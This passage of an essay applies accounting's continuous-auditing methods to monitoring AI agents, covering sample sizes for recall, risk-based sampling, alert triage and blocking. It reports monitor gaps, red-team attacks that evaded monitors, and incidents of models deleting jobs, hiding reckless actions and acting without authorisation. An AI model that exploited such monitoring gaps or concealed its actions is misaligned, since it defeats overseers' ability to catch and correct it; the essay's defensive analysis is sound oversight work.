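To demonstrate a recall of 90%, the company would have to rule out eleven or more misses. If it checks a share *f* of the unflagged actions, the chance of finding none of eleven misses is about (1 − *f*)^11, which falls to 5% when *f* is 24%. The company would then have to check about 236,000 actions from a single day.

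The company can spread the work over time. If it checks 1,000 unflagged actions a day for 30 days and finds no violations, it has checked the same 30,000 items and gets the same lower limit of 49% for the whole month. Ten or eleven people could do this. But the result is an average, so a complete failure of the monitor for two days might not show up in it.

Reviewers will find more missed violations if they concentrate on actions that scored just below the threshold, and those misses are also the most useful for improving the monitor. The company still needs a random sample of low-scoring actions, because a violation that the monitor does not recognise at all will get a low score.

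Anthropic's April report describes checks of this sort on the models it uses to monitor training and to score tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's score. They found few important misses. Anthropic gives no sample size, but it can be roughly estimated from the hours. At five minutes per transcript, ten hours would cover 120 transcripts, and finding no misses in 120 would rule out only miss rates above about 2.5%.

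An easier way to estimate recall is to plant known violations, as Kogan and colleagues did in purchasing records. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into one day's activity, and the second stage of its monitoring forwarded four. With only five transcripts, that stage's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. A larger set would narrow that range, but only for the kinds of attack it contained.

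Misses can also occur between stages. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computers. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the monitoring system, probably because the second stage focuses on the most serious risks. A company with several stages should therefore sample the items that each stage discards, including those an earlier stage flagged.

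### Sampling by risk

Auditors have long checked large or unusual transactions more often than routine ones. Anthropic applies the same idea to its employees' use of agents. One monitor reads all model output, including reasoning, from the most common agent programs. A second monitor also reads the input. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which those programs take an action, 0.2% of other internal activity that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of everything. It also receives whatever the first monitor flags.

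A monitor that samples 25% of actions will see part of most tasks, because a task usually contains many actions. If a task has ten, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 94%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2%. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August all happened in activity that the company sampled at 0.2%. Whoever sets the rates has to guess where the danger is, and a low rate makes a wrong guess hard to discover.

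Unequal sampling rates also make violations harder to count. Suppose reviewers find two violations in a group sampled at 25% and one in a group sampled at 0.2%. The best estimate is eight violations in the first group and 500 in the second. The second estimate rests on a single violation, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,800. Still, a company that compared only the raw counts would put most of its effort into the wrong group.

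The rates could also depend on whether an action can be undone. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study of agent use, 0.8% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones, few enough for a capable model to review them all. A company could then sample the other 992,000.

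Storing every trace lets a company widen its checks later. For eleven months, a fault kept Anthropic's usual filters for biological weapons from running on about 133 million exchanges with people its contractors had hired to give feedback. The fault also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. According to rud.is, because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could later scan them with a model, though too late to block anything. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse.

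### What disappears in a total

Another way to reduce the work is *aggregation*, which means testing totals instead of individual transactions. A company with 50 suppliers and 10,000 orders a year could test 2,600 totals, one per supplier per week.

Small errors are harder to see in a total. Suppose order values have a standard deviation of $200, and an auditor investigates anything more than two standard deviations from the average. An error in a single order stands out if it exceeds $400. If the orders are independent, the total of 100 orders has a standard deviation of $200 × √100, or $2,000, so an error must exceed $4,000 to stand out. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the total.

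*Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-layer system meant to keep the benefit of totals while losing less detail. The first layer uses fixed rules to sort a company's journal entries into known types, adds up the entries of each type, and sets aside any entry that fits no rule. The second looks for entries that violate controls. The third uses statistical models to find departures from the company's usual behaviour. Yoon and colleagues tested the system on a construction company's records and report that it made the audit more effective and more efficient.

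Svanberg and colleagues, however, cite the same study as evidence that aggregation can make an audit less effective, and add that highly aggregated tests can be as little as 50% accurate. The two views are compatible, because Yoon and colleagues remove the odd entries before adding up the rest. The choice of total matters too. A daily total for the whole company hides a split order, while a weekly total for each supplier catches the third desk.

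Agent monitors aggregate records by summarising them in words. Anthropic uses a model to summarise flagged transcripts, then to summarise the summaries, and about 30 of the results reach a researcher each week. A summary such as "the agent compared suppliers and ordered furniture" would be accurate for the three desks but omit the violation. Under a safer procedure, suggested by the approach of Yoon and colleagues, the software could reduce forty routine catalogue searches to one line but keep every order, every request for approval and every action of an unfamiliar type in full.

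### Does materiality carry over?

Auditors look only for material errors, those large enough to affect decisions. A sample of a few hundred records can therefore be enough for an ordinary audit, even though the table of sample sizes shows that it can rule out only error rates of about 1% or higher.

Suppose the purchasing agent spends $4 million a year, and the auditors set materiality at $80,000, or 2% of the total. They can treat the spending as four million separate dollars, pick dollars at random, and check the order each one belongs to. Accountants call this *monetary-unit sampling*. It makes a $1,000 order ten times as likely to be picked as a $100 order. By the same formula, if the auditors pick 149 dollars and find no errors in the orders they belong to, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, that 2% or more of the spending is wrong.

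Monetary-unit sampling works because a payment can usually be wrong by no more than its recorded amount. Many of an agent's actions have no such limit on the harm they can do. An email that gives a supplier its competitors' prices costs nothing to send, so this method would never select it. Anthropic's April report makes a similar point about sabotage of important research, where most of the harm may come from rare opportunities with large effects.

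A small violation can also reveal how an agent behaves elsewhere. If the purchasing agent forges a manager's approval for a $5 box of pens, the company has lost at most $5, but the same model may be handling payroll. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had been dishonest about reckless actions, or had tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. Anthropic reported this even though the rate would fall below any materiality threshold based on frequency. Ruling out a rate that low by random sampling would take about 1.5 million outputs with no such behavior.

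One argument for keeping materiality is that without it, reviewers would give a $3 rounding error as much attention as a leaked database and would soon run out of time. Accountants also don't judge materiality by size alone. A small misstatement can be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

It therefore seems best to apply materiality only to harms that have a monetary cost with an upper limit, such as a late delivery or an overpriced chair. Forged approvals, disclosure of confidential data and interference with the monitor should count at any size. The company can also set a limit itself. If the agent pays with a card that the bank refuses to charge beyond $1,000 a day, the company knows how much the agent could lose through that card and can use the accountants' method for those payments. Small violations still need to be added up, because a hundred overcharges of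 $900 together exceed the $80,000 that the auditors would have considered material.

### What the checks cost

In accounting, an automated test takes a lot of work to build but little to run. Svanberg and colleagues note that systems for ranking exceptions have needed complicated set-up, a lot of auditors' time and continuing maintenance, and that a design made for one organisation may not suit another. Staff changes add to the maintenance. Accounting researcher Joe Brazel says many auditors develop their own data tests and often hand them down to their successors (NC State, 2025). A successor who doesn't know why a test excludes something, such as the canteen, will find it hard to judge whether the exclusion still makes sense.

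For agents, running the checks can itself be expensive if a language model does the reading. The usual answer is to run a cheap check on everything and a costlier one on whatever the cheap check flags. Assume some prices for the million-action company:

| Check | Actions a day | Cost per action | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple code or a probe | 1,000,000 | $0.0001 | $100 |
| Language model | 50,000 | $0.02 | $1,000 |
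| Person | 500 | $5 | $2,500 |

The total is $3,600 a day, compared with $20,000 for a model that reads everything. Human review accounts for more than two thirds of the cost, although people see only one action in 2,000. Checking in stages also lowers recall. If the three stages catch 95%, 90% and 90% of the violations that reach them, together they catch 77%.

At these prices, reviewing 1,000 random unflagged actions a day would cost $5,000, more than all the ordinary checking. A language model could review them for $20, but the result would cover only the kinds of violation the model can recognise.

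According to Anthropic's April figures, the monitor that reads both input and output flags about 1% of the activity it examines, and the second stage discards 95% of those flags. An earlier version, which did not reason before answering, flagged 0.3%. The reasoning version stopped 7.5 of ten attack strategies that a METR researcher had designed with moderate effort, compared with five for the earlier one (the half point reflects a strategy that sometimes worked). Neither version detected the researcher's best strategy. The reasoning version detected more attacks but also produced about three times as many flags to process.

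In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. The company requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. For its Astra model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring.

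eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates it. If a workload uses 100 units of computing and its monitor uses 20, the monitor takes a sixth of the combined 120. Its share of the whole cluster is smaller still if OpenAI leaves some workloads out.

The cost of monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity is monitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which outside researchers estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the estimate as roughly 75% to 94%. It applies to the system as it stood on and before July 21, which OpenAI was already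 expanding. If violations were equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, a monitor that caught 95% of the violations in the activity it covered would have caught between 71% and 89% of all violations. Violations may well have been more common in unmonitored activity, since unusual projects are the most likely to fall outside a standard system.

Skipping checks may cost a company more later. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to investigate 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data after its agents' unauthorised activity. Earlier monitoring could have narrowed the search, though it would not have saved all of that money, because some investigation follows any serious incident.

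The amount to check is also growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the agent use of OpenAI's researchers by what it would cost at the company's public prices. If the million-action company's agent use doubled every month for six months, it would have 64 million actions a day. A clean sample of 30,000 unflagged actions would still rule out a miss rate of 0.01%, but that rate would mean about 6,300 misses a day instead of 99.

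## Handling alerts

When the purchasing agent orders its third $400 desk in a week, the weekly-total test raises an exception and sends an alert. The company then has to link the alert to any others about the same purchase, decide how urgent it is, and send it to the right person. That person has to find out what happened, judge whether the agent broke a rule, and correct whatever they still can. If the test was at fault, somebody has to change it.

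Accountants worked on tests for detecting exceptions long before they worked on handling the alerts those tests produce. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, found that the main designs for continuous auditing detected exceptions but left auditors to deal with them. Both of the working systems they discuss, the Siemens pilot and a set of ten audit modules inside the accounting program Microsoft Great Plains, produced more alarms than people could process. The designers of the Great Plains modules left this problem to future research.

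### Four levels of alarm

Vasarhelyi reported that experience at AT&T had shown the need for several levels of alarm:

1. minor alarms about the working of the audit system itself;
2. low-level operational alarms for the managers who run the process;
3. higher-level alarms for the auditor, which trigger an "exception audit";
4. high-level alarms that warn auditors and top management of a serious crisis.

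It makes sense to separate alarms by who can act on them, because an engineer can fix a billing report that fails to arrive, while an auditor can do little about it. But the word "minor" does not suit the first level when the monitor watches an AI agent, because a monitor that is down raises no alerts, and the people who read the queue may conclude that the agent is behaving well. In OpenAI's account of the July break-in, the monitor that would have given early warning was not running.

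For the purchasing agent, the four levels might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who receives the alert | When someone must read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the monitor | Orders are reaching suppliers, but the monitor has received no tool calls for ten minutes | The engineer on call | Within minutes |
| Operating problem | The agent has tried forty times to order a discontinued printer | The purchasing manager | The same day |
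| Exception | The third desk brings unapproved spending with one supplier to $1,200 | A reviewer outside the purchasing department | Before the supplier ships the desks |
| Crisis | The agent has added a supplier to the approved list and paid it | The head of internal audit, the finance director and the security team | Immediately |

The manager who never answered the request for the desks is an obvious person to ask about them, but should not be able to close the alert, because the unanswered request is part of what went wrong.

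The deadlines depend on how long the company can still undo the action. If the supplier ships at eight in the morning and the reviewers start work at nine, they will see the alert too late, and the company needs a control that holds the order automatically.

Accountants have little experience with deadlines this short. Perols and Murthy cite a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 57% of firms that had or were planning continuous auditing or monitoring worked quarterly, 34% monthly and only 9% daily. Best, Singh and Halliday (2023) interviewed six assurance professionals in Australia for *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*. They describe an even slower approach, in which a single exception raises no alarm but more than three months of exceptions might. That could suit a measure such as the share of staff who have finished their security training, but the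 purchasing agent places about 2,500 orders in three months.

### Alarm floods at Siemens

Many of the changed settings that the Siemens pilot could flag were harmless. Best and colleagues report concern that auditors would ignore the alarms or switch them off, especially while the system was new.

Alles and colleagues responded by arranging the alarms in a hierarchy and choosing the recipients by role. For example, if head office lengthens the standard payment period and thirty subsidiaries change the same setting overnight, a hierarchical system can send one alert about the change, with the thirty settings listed beneath it, instead of thirty separate alerts. AT&T's nested flowcharts were similar, with a count of current alarms at the top and the details on lower levels.

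Best and colleagues give an example from computer security of routing alerts by role. The board might receive an alert only when more than 5% of employees have failed both their basic security training and the last five phishing tests (fake scam emails a company sends its own staff). The chief information officer and the head of human resources would use the same data to follow every missed training session and everyone who had failed the last two tests, so the board would not have to read about individual employees.

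The Siemens system also made it easy to switch whole groups of controls on and off. Perols and Murthy object that this throws away useful information. Suppose one group of tests raises 1,000 alerts a month, of which 2% are real, and another raises 20, of which half are real. Switching off the first group removes 98% of the alerts, but the company then misses 20 of the 30 violations it would have found.

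It would be safer to leave the noisy tests running and store their exceptions without sending them. A stored exception could then become an alert if another test flagged the same purchase. If the company has to switch a test off, it should name someone responsible for the decision and set a date for switching it back on. Otherwise, a test switched off during a busy week may stay off for months.

The right response to a flood of alarms also depends on its cause. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* attributes alarm floods to false positives and warns that they can incapacitate an internal audit department. But a professional interviewed by Best and colleagues described floods caused by widespread failure to follow policy. Most of those alarms were presumably correct, but there were so many that people switched them off. Another interviewee thought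 a flood might mean the company expected too much of its controls.

These explanations need opposite remedies, so somebody should investigate a random sample of the alerts before changing anything. If most of the purchasing agent's alerts are about the canteen's coffee, the company should narrow the test. If most are about orders that the agent split after managers ignored its requests, a narrower test would hide the problem. The company should instead appoint a second person to answer requests when the first is away, and stop the agent from placing the order in the meantime.

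### Combining exceptions before people see them

People are bad at reviewing a raw list of exceptions. Perols and Murthy cite decision-making research from 1974 to 1990, which found that people are generally poor at combining several pieces of evidence and are overloaded by too much information. People also take mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reviewer who has just closed twenty harmless alerts about coffee may therefore expect the next one to be harmless too.

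Perols and Murthy propose that software should do the combining. They borrow the idea from *information fusion*, a field that grew out of defence research and merges readings from many sensors into one assessment. Their example is a purchase order, number 1015, that exceeds the approval threshold and has no supervisor's approval. The system handles it in four layers:

1. A monitoring module raises the exception and collects facts about it, such as the date, the buyer and the amount above the threshold.
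2. An aggregator attaches the exception to whatever it concerns, which may be the order, the buyer, the supervisor, the supplier or the approval process. It then adds facts that no single order contains, such as how many orders broke the threshold in the past week.
3. Several statistical or machine-learning models use these facts to estimate the probability that the approval process is not working.
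4. A final layer combines the estimates into one probability for the whole purchasing system, and notifies an auditor if it is above a threshold.

The second layer would help most with the purchasing agent. Buying the third desk may trigger one exception for the weekly total, one for the open request and one from a language-model judge. A reviewer should receive all three as a single case that also includes the purchases of the first two desks. An exception can belong to more than one case. For example, the desks may also belong to a case about repeated requests to the same manager, if they are the fifth purchase this month to follow one.

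The upper layers are harder to build. The models need past examples of the purchasing system known to be working or failing, and a company may have only a few examples of failure. A single probability for the whole system can also hide one serious event. If the agent forges one approval among a thousand proper orders, the system may still appear to be working, so forged approvals should go straight to a person.

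Perols and Murthy's system could pass every estimate to the auditor, who would choose what to investigate. They prefer this option when nobody knows what false alarms and missed violations cost. They also suggest keeping the raw exceptions available for manual review, to catch mistakes made in combining them. They assessed the design themselves against published guidelines for design research, so their paper is better evidence of what a system should do than of how well one would work.

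### Ranking the cases

Even after grouping, there may be more cases than reviewers have time for. Accounting researchers have proposed several ways to rank them, and Svanberg and colleagues review the main ones.

Hussein Issa's 2013 doctoral thesis used *suspicion scores*, in which auditors decide how suspicious it is to break each rule. For the purchasing agent, an open request for the same goods might add four points, a weekly total above $1,000 three points, and a new supplier one point. Issa proposed surveying practitioners to set the points for each rule. The scores are easy to understand, but an order can score low either because there is good evidence that it is proper or because there is hardly any evidence at all.

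*Belief functions* keep those two situations apart. Each piece of evidence gives some support to "violation", some to "proper", and leaves the rest undecided. Suppose the open request supports a violation with 0.6 and leaves 0.4 undecided, while the weekly total supports it with 0.5 and leaves 0.5 undecided. Under the standard rule for combining them, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 remains undecided and support for a violation rises to 0.8. Now the reviewer finds a note suggesting that the desks were for three different offices, which supports "proper" with 0.5:

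```
violation   0.8 × 0.5   =  0.4
proper      0.2 × 0.5   =  0.1
undecided   0.2 × 0.5   =  0.1
conflict    0.8 × 0.5   =  0.4   (discarded)

divide the rest by 0.6:
violation 0.67,  proper 0.17,  undecided 0.17
```

The starting figure of 0.8 is probably too high, because the standard rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent and these two tests are not.

*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) combined belief functions with learning, so that the results of investigations changed later rankings of exceptions. It also used a program that learns rules from confirmed errors. *Rule induction from exceptions and outliers for continuous auditing* (Tojiboyev, 2025) reports that this program produced 30 new rules. Svanberg and colleagues accept that the method ranks exceptions better than random selection, but object that its rankings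 become harder to interpret as the system learns.

Rozario and Issa returned to simpler weights in 2020. Their ranking put about four of the US county's seven real duplicate payments in the top 15% of the list. Auditors using it would do roughly 260 reviews for each duplicate found, compared with about 1,000 if they picked at random, but the method's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Svanberg and colleagues also mention a figure of three quarters, which must come from a different count because three quarters of seven is not a whole number.

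None of these results shows which method is best. Svanberg and colleagues say the literature lacks evidence comparing how well different designs control the number of exceptions. A company with a new agent should probably start with a simple points system, because reviewers can see why a case ranks high and challenge the weights. Methods that learn from past cases need a supply of confirmed violations, which the company will not have yet.

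A ranked list can also be repetitive. If an update to the agent's model changes how it fills in delivery addresses, the top forty cases may all be the same mistake. Tojiboyev proposes choosing exceptions that are as different from one another as possible. The reviewer could then read two or three of the forty, correct the cause, and move on to other cases.

Accounting scores also leave out urgency, which matters more for an agent. A case with a 90% chance of being a $50 violation has an expected loss of $45, while one with a 10% chance of being a $1,000 violation has an expected loss of $100. Reviewers should check the second case first, especially if the supplier will ship that order in an hour. If the order in the first case has already arrived and the company cannot return it, a quick review prevents no loss, although the company may still learn from it later.

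### What to send with an alert

An alert that reads "weekly total exceeded" leaves the reviewer to reconstruct the whole purchase. Best and colleagues found that a lack of context for the recipient was a key barrier to adopting this kind of monitoring. For the desks, the alert should include:

- the rule, and the version of the test that flagged the order;
- the three orders, with times and amounts;
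- the unanswered request, and the person who received it;
- the latest time at which the company can cancel each order;
- a link to the full trace.

An alert should also include any evidence that might clear the agent, such as a later approval from the manager's own account. A reviewer who sees only the suspicious facts has to search for an innocent explanation and may not have time.

If the alert comes from a machine-learning score, the reviewer also needs to know what produced it. Svanberg and colleagues use a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose the average order scores 0.01 and the third desk scores 0.41. SHAP might attribute 0.25 of the difference to the open request, 0.12 to the weekly total and 0.03 to the product, so the reviewer can start with the request.

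Svanberg and colleagues suggest that this lets auditors understand exceptions in a causal context. That claim goes too far, because SHAP only explains why the program gave the order a high score. If the program has learned to score Friday orders higher, SHAP will correctly attribute part of the score to Friday, even if the day has nothing to do with the violation.

The reviewer should have access to the agent's own account of the purchase but should not see it first. It may be accurate, but it may also be persuasive for the wrong reasons. The reviewer has to check a note such as "replacement for damaged desk, already agreed" against records the agent cannot change.

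Better evidence does not guarantee a good decision. The paid testers of Claude Code let most of the dangerous commands through. A company can measure its own reviewers by planting known violations in the queue at different hours. If the reviewers catch 80% in the morning and 50% late in the afternoon, shorter shifts would probably help more than a better ranking of alerts.

### When may a second model close an alert?

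Companies increasingly use a second model to read alerts before people do. The million-action company, with its 10,094 alerts a day, shows why. Suppose a second model closes 95% of the false alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones:

| | Without a second model | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for people to read | 10,094 | about 585 |
| Real violations among them | 95 | about 85 |
| Precision | 0.9% | about 15% |
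| Reviewers needed, at five minutes an alert | 105 | about 6 |

The company needs about 100 fewer reviewers, but the second model closes the alerts on nine or ten real violations a day. The 95% is close to the share of flags that Anthropic's second stage discards, while the 90% is an assumption. Losses of this kind do occur, as with the jobs that Claude Mythos Preview deleted.

Whether such losses are acceptable depends on the alert. A second model can safely close most alerts about the canteen if it checks the supplier, product and amount against a standing order that a person has approved. A mistake would cost a few hundred dollars at most. The model could also close the alert about the desks if it found a valid approval in the manager's own account. If it finds no approval, it can collect the orders and the request, but a person should decide.

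The second model should never close an alert about a forged approval, a leak of confidential data or a fault in the monitor. These alerts are rare enough for people to read, and wrongly closing one could do serious damage.

The reviewing model should cite the record that justified closing each alert, so that software or a person can check it. A statement such as "The order appears legitimate" is not enough. Asking for a record also gives some protection against text that the agent wrote to influence the reviewer. Using a different model from the agent's may also help, because two copies of one model could make the same mistake about what counts as a single purchase.

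People should also check a random sample of the closures. In the example, the second model closes about 9,500 alerts a day, and roughly one in a thousand is a real violation. Reviewers who check 300 closures a day would find a violation about every three days. These checks take 25 hours of work a day, or about three more people. The company would still need far fewer people than without the second model, and it would have some idea of what the model misses.

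### Closing the case and changing the test

Suppose the reviewer confirms that the agent split the order for the desks. The company can cancel the third desk or ask the manager to approve all three. But if it does only that, the agent will probably do the same next time. The IIA advises auditors to look for the root cause, which may be that a control is badly designed, badly carried out, or both. Here, the manager did not answer, and nothing stopped the agent from ordering while the request was open.

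The IIA also recommends giving every action plan an owner and a planned completion date, and using later monitoring to check whether the plan worked. Some of the professionals Best and colleagues interviewed handle alarms as tickets in their IT department's system for faults. A ticket stays open until someone records what they did about it, so it is harder to ignore than an email.

Why a case was closed matters as much as whether it was closed. Vasarhelyi asked whether flagged transactions should fall into categories such as fraudulent, erroneous and irrelevant. He also wanted people to record their diagnoses of system problems under a common scheme, and to check later whether the corrections had worked. He admitted that very little had been done to validate the rules built into AT&T's system.

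For an agent's alerts, a short list of outcomes would be enough: a violation, a proper action that the test should not have flagged, an error in the data, or undecided. The "undecided" option is important because if reviewers have to mark every unclear case as a false alarm, the company will underestimate the monitor's precision and may narrow a good test.

Missed violations can also improve the tests. Tojiboyev gives three reasons why a monitor misses an error, and the purchasing agent illustrates each. The monitor may lack the necessary data, as when the agent buys chairs through a browser that nobody has connected. There may be no test for the error, as when the agent splits a purchase between two suppliers. Or the test may have the wrong threshold, as when the company raises the weekly limit to $1,700 and misses the desks.

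Tojiboyev's main proposal is to learn new tests from *outliers*, records that look unusual but break no existing rule. Auditors investigate some outliers and label the real errors. A program then looks for simple conditions that separate the errors from ordinary records, and auditors can add those conditions to the tests. Tojiboyev argues that auditors learn more from outliers than from exceptions, because existing tests already find exceptions. Auditors therefore have to divide their limited time between known risks and unfamiliar ones.

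The experiment used nine months of payroll records from a US non-profit. A program found 268 outliers and grouped them into 20 clusters, and Tojiboyev labelled 11 of the clusters as errors. Each month, a decision-tree program learned rules from up to six months of data, and Tojiboyev applied them to the following month. A rule could use at most three conditions, had to cover at least three errors, and could flag no more than one proper payment for each error.

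Overall, 78% of the payments the rules flagged were labelled errors, and the rules caught 72% of all labelled errors. In the first two monthly tests they caught only 33% and 27%, because the program had so few examples. After that, they caught between 68% and 100%. One rule at first flagged tuition payments of $75 or more, and the program later lowered the limit to between $65 and $69. Of the 45 payments this rule flagged, 44 were labelled errors.

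These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Nobody had established that the payments labelled as errors were wrong. Tojiboyev chose them by cluster, so they were close together in the data, and simple conditions can separate such groups fairly easily. Real violations may be more scattered. An agent can split an order, rent the goods or disguise part of the price as delivery, and the resulting records have little in common.

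The method also treats every ordinary-looking record as correct, although nobody has investigated it. If the agent has been splitting orders in a way that looks normal, the program learns from those orders to treat splitting as normal. The random checks of unflagged actions can reduce this problem by supplying some examples of violations that look ordinary. Requiring at least three errors for each rule is sensible for payroll, but a company should write a test for forged approvals by hand after the first one.

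A person should approve each new test and try it on past orders before it goes live. The trial shows how many alerts the test would have raised and may reveal old violations that nobody noticed.

### Signs that a queue is failing

The IIA expects a new system to flag many transactions at first and the workload to fall as the company improves its controls and tests. A shrinking queue can therefore reflect these improvements, but it may also mean that someone has switched off tests or that reviewers are closing alerts without reading them. Three measures help distinguish these causes.

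The first is the age of open alerts. If 60 alerts arrive every day and the team closes 50, there will be 300 open after 30 working days, or six days' work. Long delays begin before the team falls behind, however. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and alerts that arrive at random,

```
average time from arrival to closure  =  review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)
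```

With five-minute reviews, an alert takes 25 minutes on average, including the wait, if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 100 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Alerts from agents tend to arrive in bursts, which makes the delays longer.

The company should measure the alerts that are still open, because the average time to closure leaves them out. A team that always takes the newest and easiest alerts may close each one within an hour while 300 harder ones wait for weeks. It would also help to report how many alerts stayed open until it was too late to undo the action.

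The second measure is the share of alerts that reviewers close without inquiry. A ticket system can record whether the reviewer opened the trace and how long the case was on the screen. Four seconds, for example, is too short to compare three orders with a request. Some quick closures are reasonable, such as those for the canteen's coffee, but then the company should change the test so that it stops raising those alerts.

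Closing alerts carelessly also distorts the other figures. If reviewers mark real violations as false alarms, the monitor's precision appears to fall, and somebody may raise the threshold to correct it. The monitor will then miss more violations because of the reviewers' mistakes. The company can detect these mistakes by planting violations, since it knows how reviewers should close those alerts.

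The third measure is the share of exceptions that repeat one the company has already closed. Repeated false alarms and repeated violations need separate counts, because a repeated false alarm means that nobody corrected the test, while a repeated violation means that the correction did not work or that nobody made one. The count of repeated violations should include small, steady failures. Best and colleagues ask whether a control with a target of 95% compliance should raise an alarm if it consistently achieves 94%. For the purchasing agent, that one-point shortfall would be 100 orders a year, and if most of them followed requests to the same manager, the company would know what to fix.

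## Reporting a violation or blocking it

When the weekly-total test flags the third desk, the company's software can send an alert and let the order go through, or it can stop the order. Accountants call a control *detective* if it finds violations after they happen and *preventive* if it stops them. A rule in the ordering program that refuses any unapproved order above $1,000 is preventive. A test that emails a reviewer after an order is placed is detective, whether it checks the day's orders at midnight or sends the email two seconds after the order.

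### Why auditors' systems mostly reported

Business software has long included preventive controls, such as credit limits and required approvals, but management ran them. Auditors' own systems mostly reported violations rather than blocking them. Vasarhelyi called auditing a form of "ex-post-facto monitoring" and wrote that a true monitoring system should let *management* intervene promptly and close to the event.

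Reporting a violation was usually enough, because companies could reverse most accounting errors. Blocking transactions would have delayed customers and suppliers whenever a test wrongly flagged one. An auditor whose software can block orders is also helping to run the purchasing department, so the auditor can't judge it independently.

A preventive control also makes every transaction wait for the check. Murthy (2004), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Continuous Monitoring Controls*, measured the effect on an online shop's order-entry program, built for the study, under low, medium and high load. Controls that only did a calculation caused no trouble at any load. Controls that looked something up in the database slowed the system only under heavy use, but controls that computed statistics over many records slowed it dramatically.

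The purchasing agent's rules fall into the same classes. The $1,000 limit needs a calculation, the supplier rule needs a lookup, and the weekly total, which is the test for split orders, needs a sum over past orders. In 2004, the weekly total would therefore have been the hardest to check before every order. An agent monitor would keep a running total for each supplier anyway, so it can look up the total instead of adding up past orders.

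Checks written as code delay an AI agent by only microseconds, so the main drawback of blocking is that the monitor can stop legitimate work by mistake.

### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose that someone reviews every exception whether or not the monitor blocks the action, so the cost of review is the same either way. Blocking then saves money on each violation the monitor catches and loses money on each false alarm:

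```
block if   v × (I + m × t)  >  a × B

v  =  violations the monitor catches
a  =  false alarms it raises in the same period
I  =  harm that nobody can undo once the action has gone through
m  =  further harm for each minute until someone responds
t  =  minutes until someone responds
B  =  cost of wrongly blocking a proper action
```

The purchasing agent's monitor catches 40 violations a year and raises 160 false alarms, so the company should block an action if a correct block prevents more than four times the harm a wrong block causes. The decision differs for a draft order, a sent order and a bank transfer.

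The agent first saves a draft order for the third desk. No supplier has received it, and it can be deleted without any loss. *I* and *m* are both zero, so blocking the draft can't be worthwhile. The monitor should at most tell the agent that the order would break a rule.

Suppose an agent orders a desk in violation of a rule. The supplier cancels orders for free until the desk ships and charges $80 afterwards. Each wrong block wastes $15 of an employee's time, so with four false alarms for each violation, blocking costs $60 per violation stopped. On a weekday morning, a reviewer can read the alert and cancel the order before the desk ships, so blocking would save nothing. On a Friday evening, with shipping on Saturday, blocking would save the $80 fee. The same test should therefore trigger only an alert in the first case and hold the order in the second.

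The harm here comes all at once, when the desk ships. The figure *m* is more useful when an agent is stuck in a loop and orders another desk every few minutes.

Now suppose the agent transfers $1,800 to a bank account the supplier has never used before. If the account belongs to a fraudster, the money may be gone in minutes, so *I* is $1,800 however quickly someone responds. If a wrong block delays a payment at a cost of $20, blocking saves money as long as there are fewer than 90 false alarms per violation. The purchasing agent's monitor is well under that limit, but the million-action company's monitor exceeds it, with about 105 false alarms per violation. That company would need a more precise test for transfers, such as one that compares the account number with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

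This formula is no more reliable than the threshold formula for very rare, very large losses, so the company should again require approval for every action that could cause such a loss.

### Predicting a violation

A monitor can also act before the agent proposes a forbidden order. A *predictive monitor* estimates the chance of a future violation. An *intervening monitor* changes what the agent reads or does to make a violation less likely. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith presented this approach for language-model agents in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) is the fuller version.

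For the three desks, the method would work like this:

1. After each step, the monitor works out what the rules still require. Once the agent has asked for approval, the remaining requirement is to order none of the desks until someone approves them.
2. The monitor has the agent's model write several possible continuations, each three steps long, without carrying them out.
3. It checks each continuation against the requirement. If the agent orders a desk in three continuations out of five, the estimated risk is 60%.
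4. If the risk is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

Alamdari and colleagues tested three interventions. In the first, the monitor sampled five possible next actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second added the requirement that was still unmet to the agent's prompt in plain language, with an instruction to double-check. The third took the next action from another copy of the model, whose prompt contained the rules but not the task.

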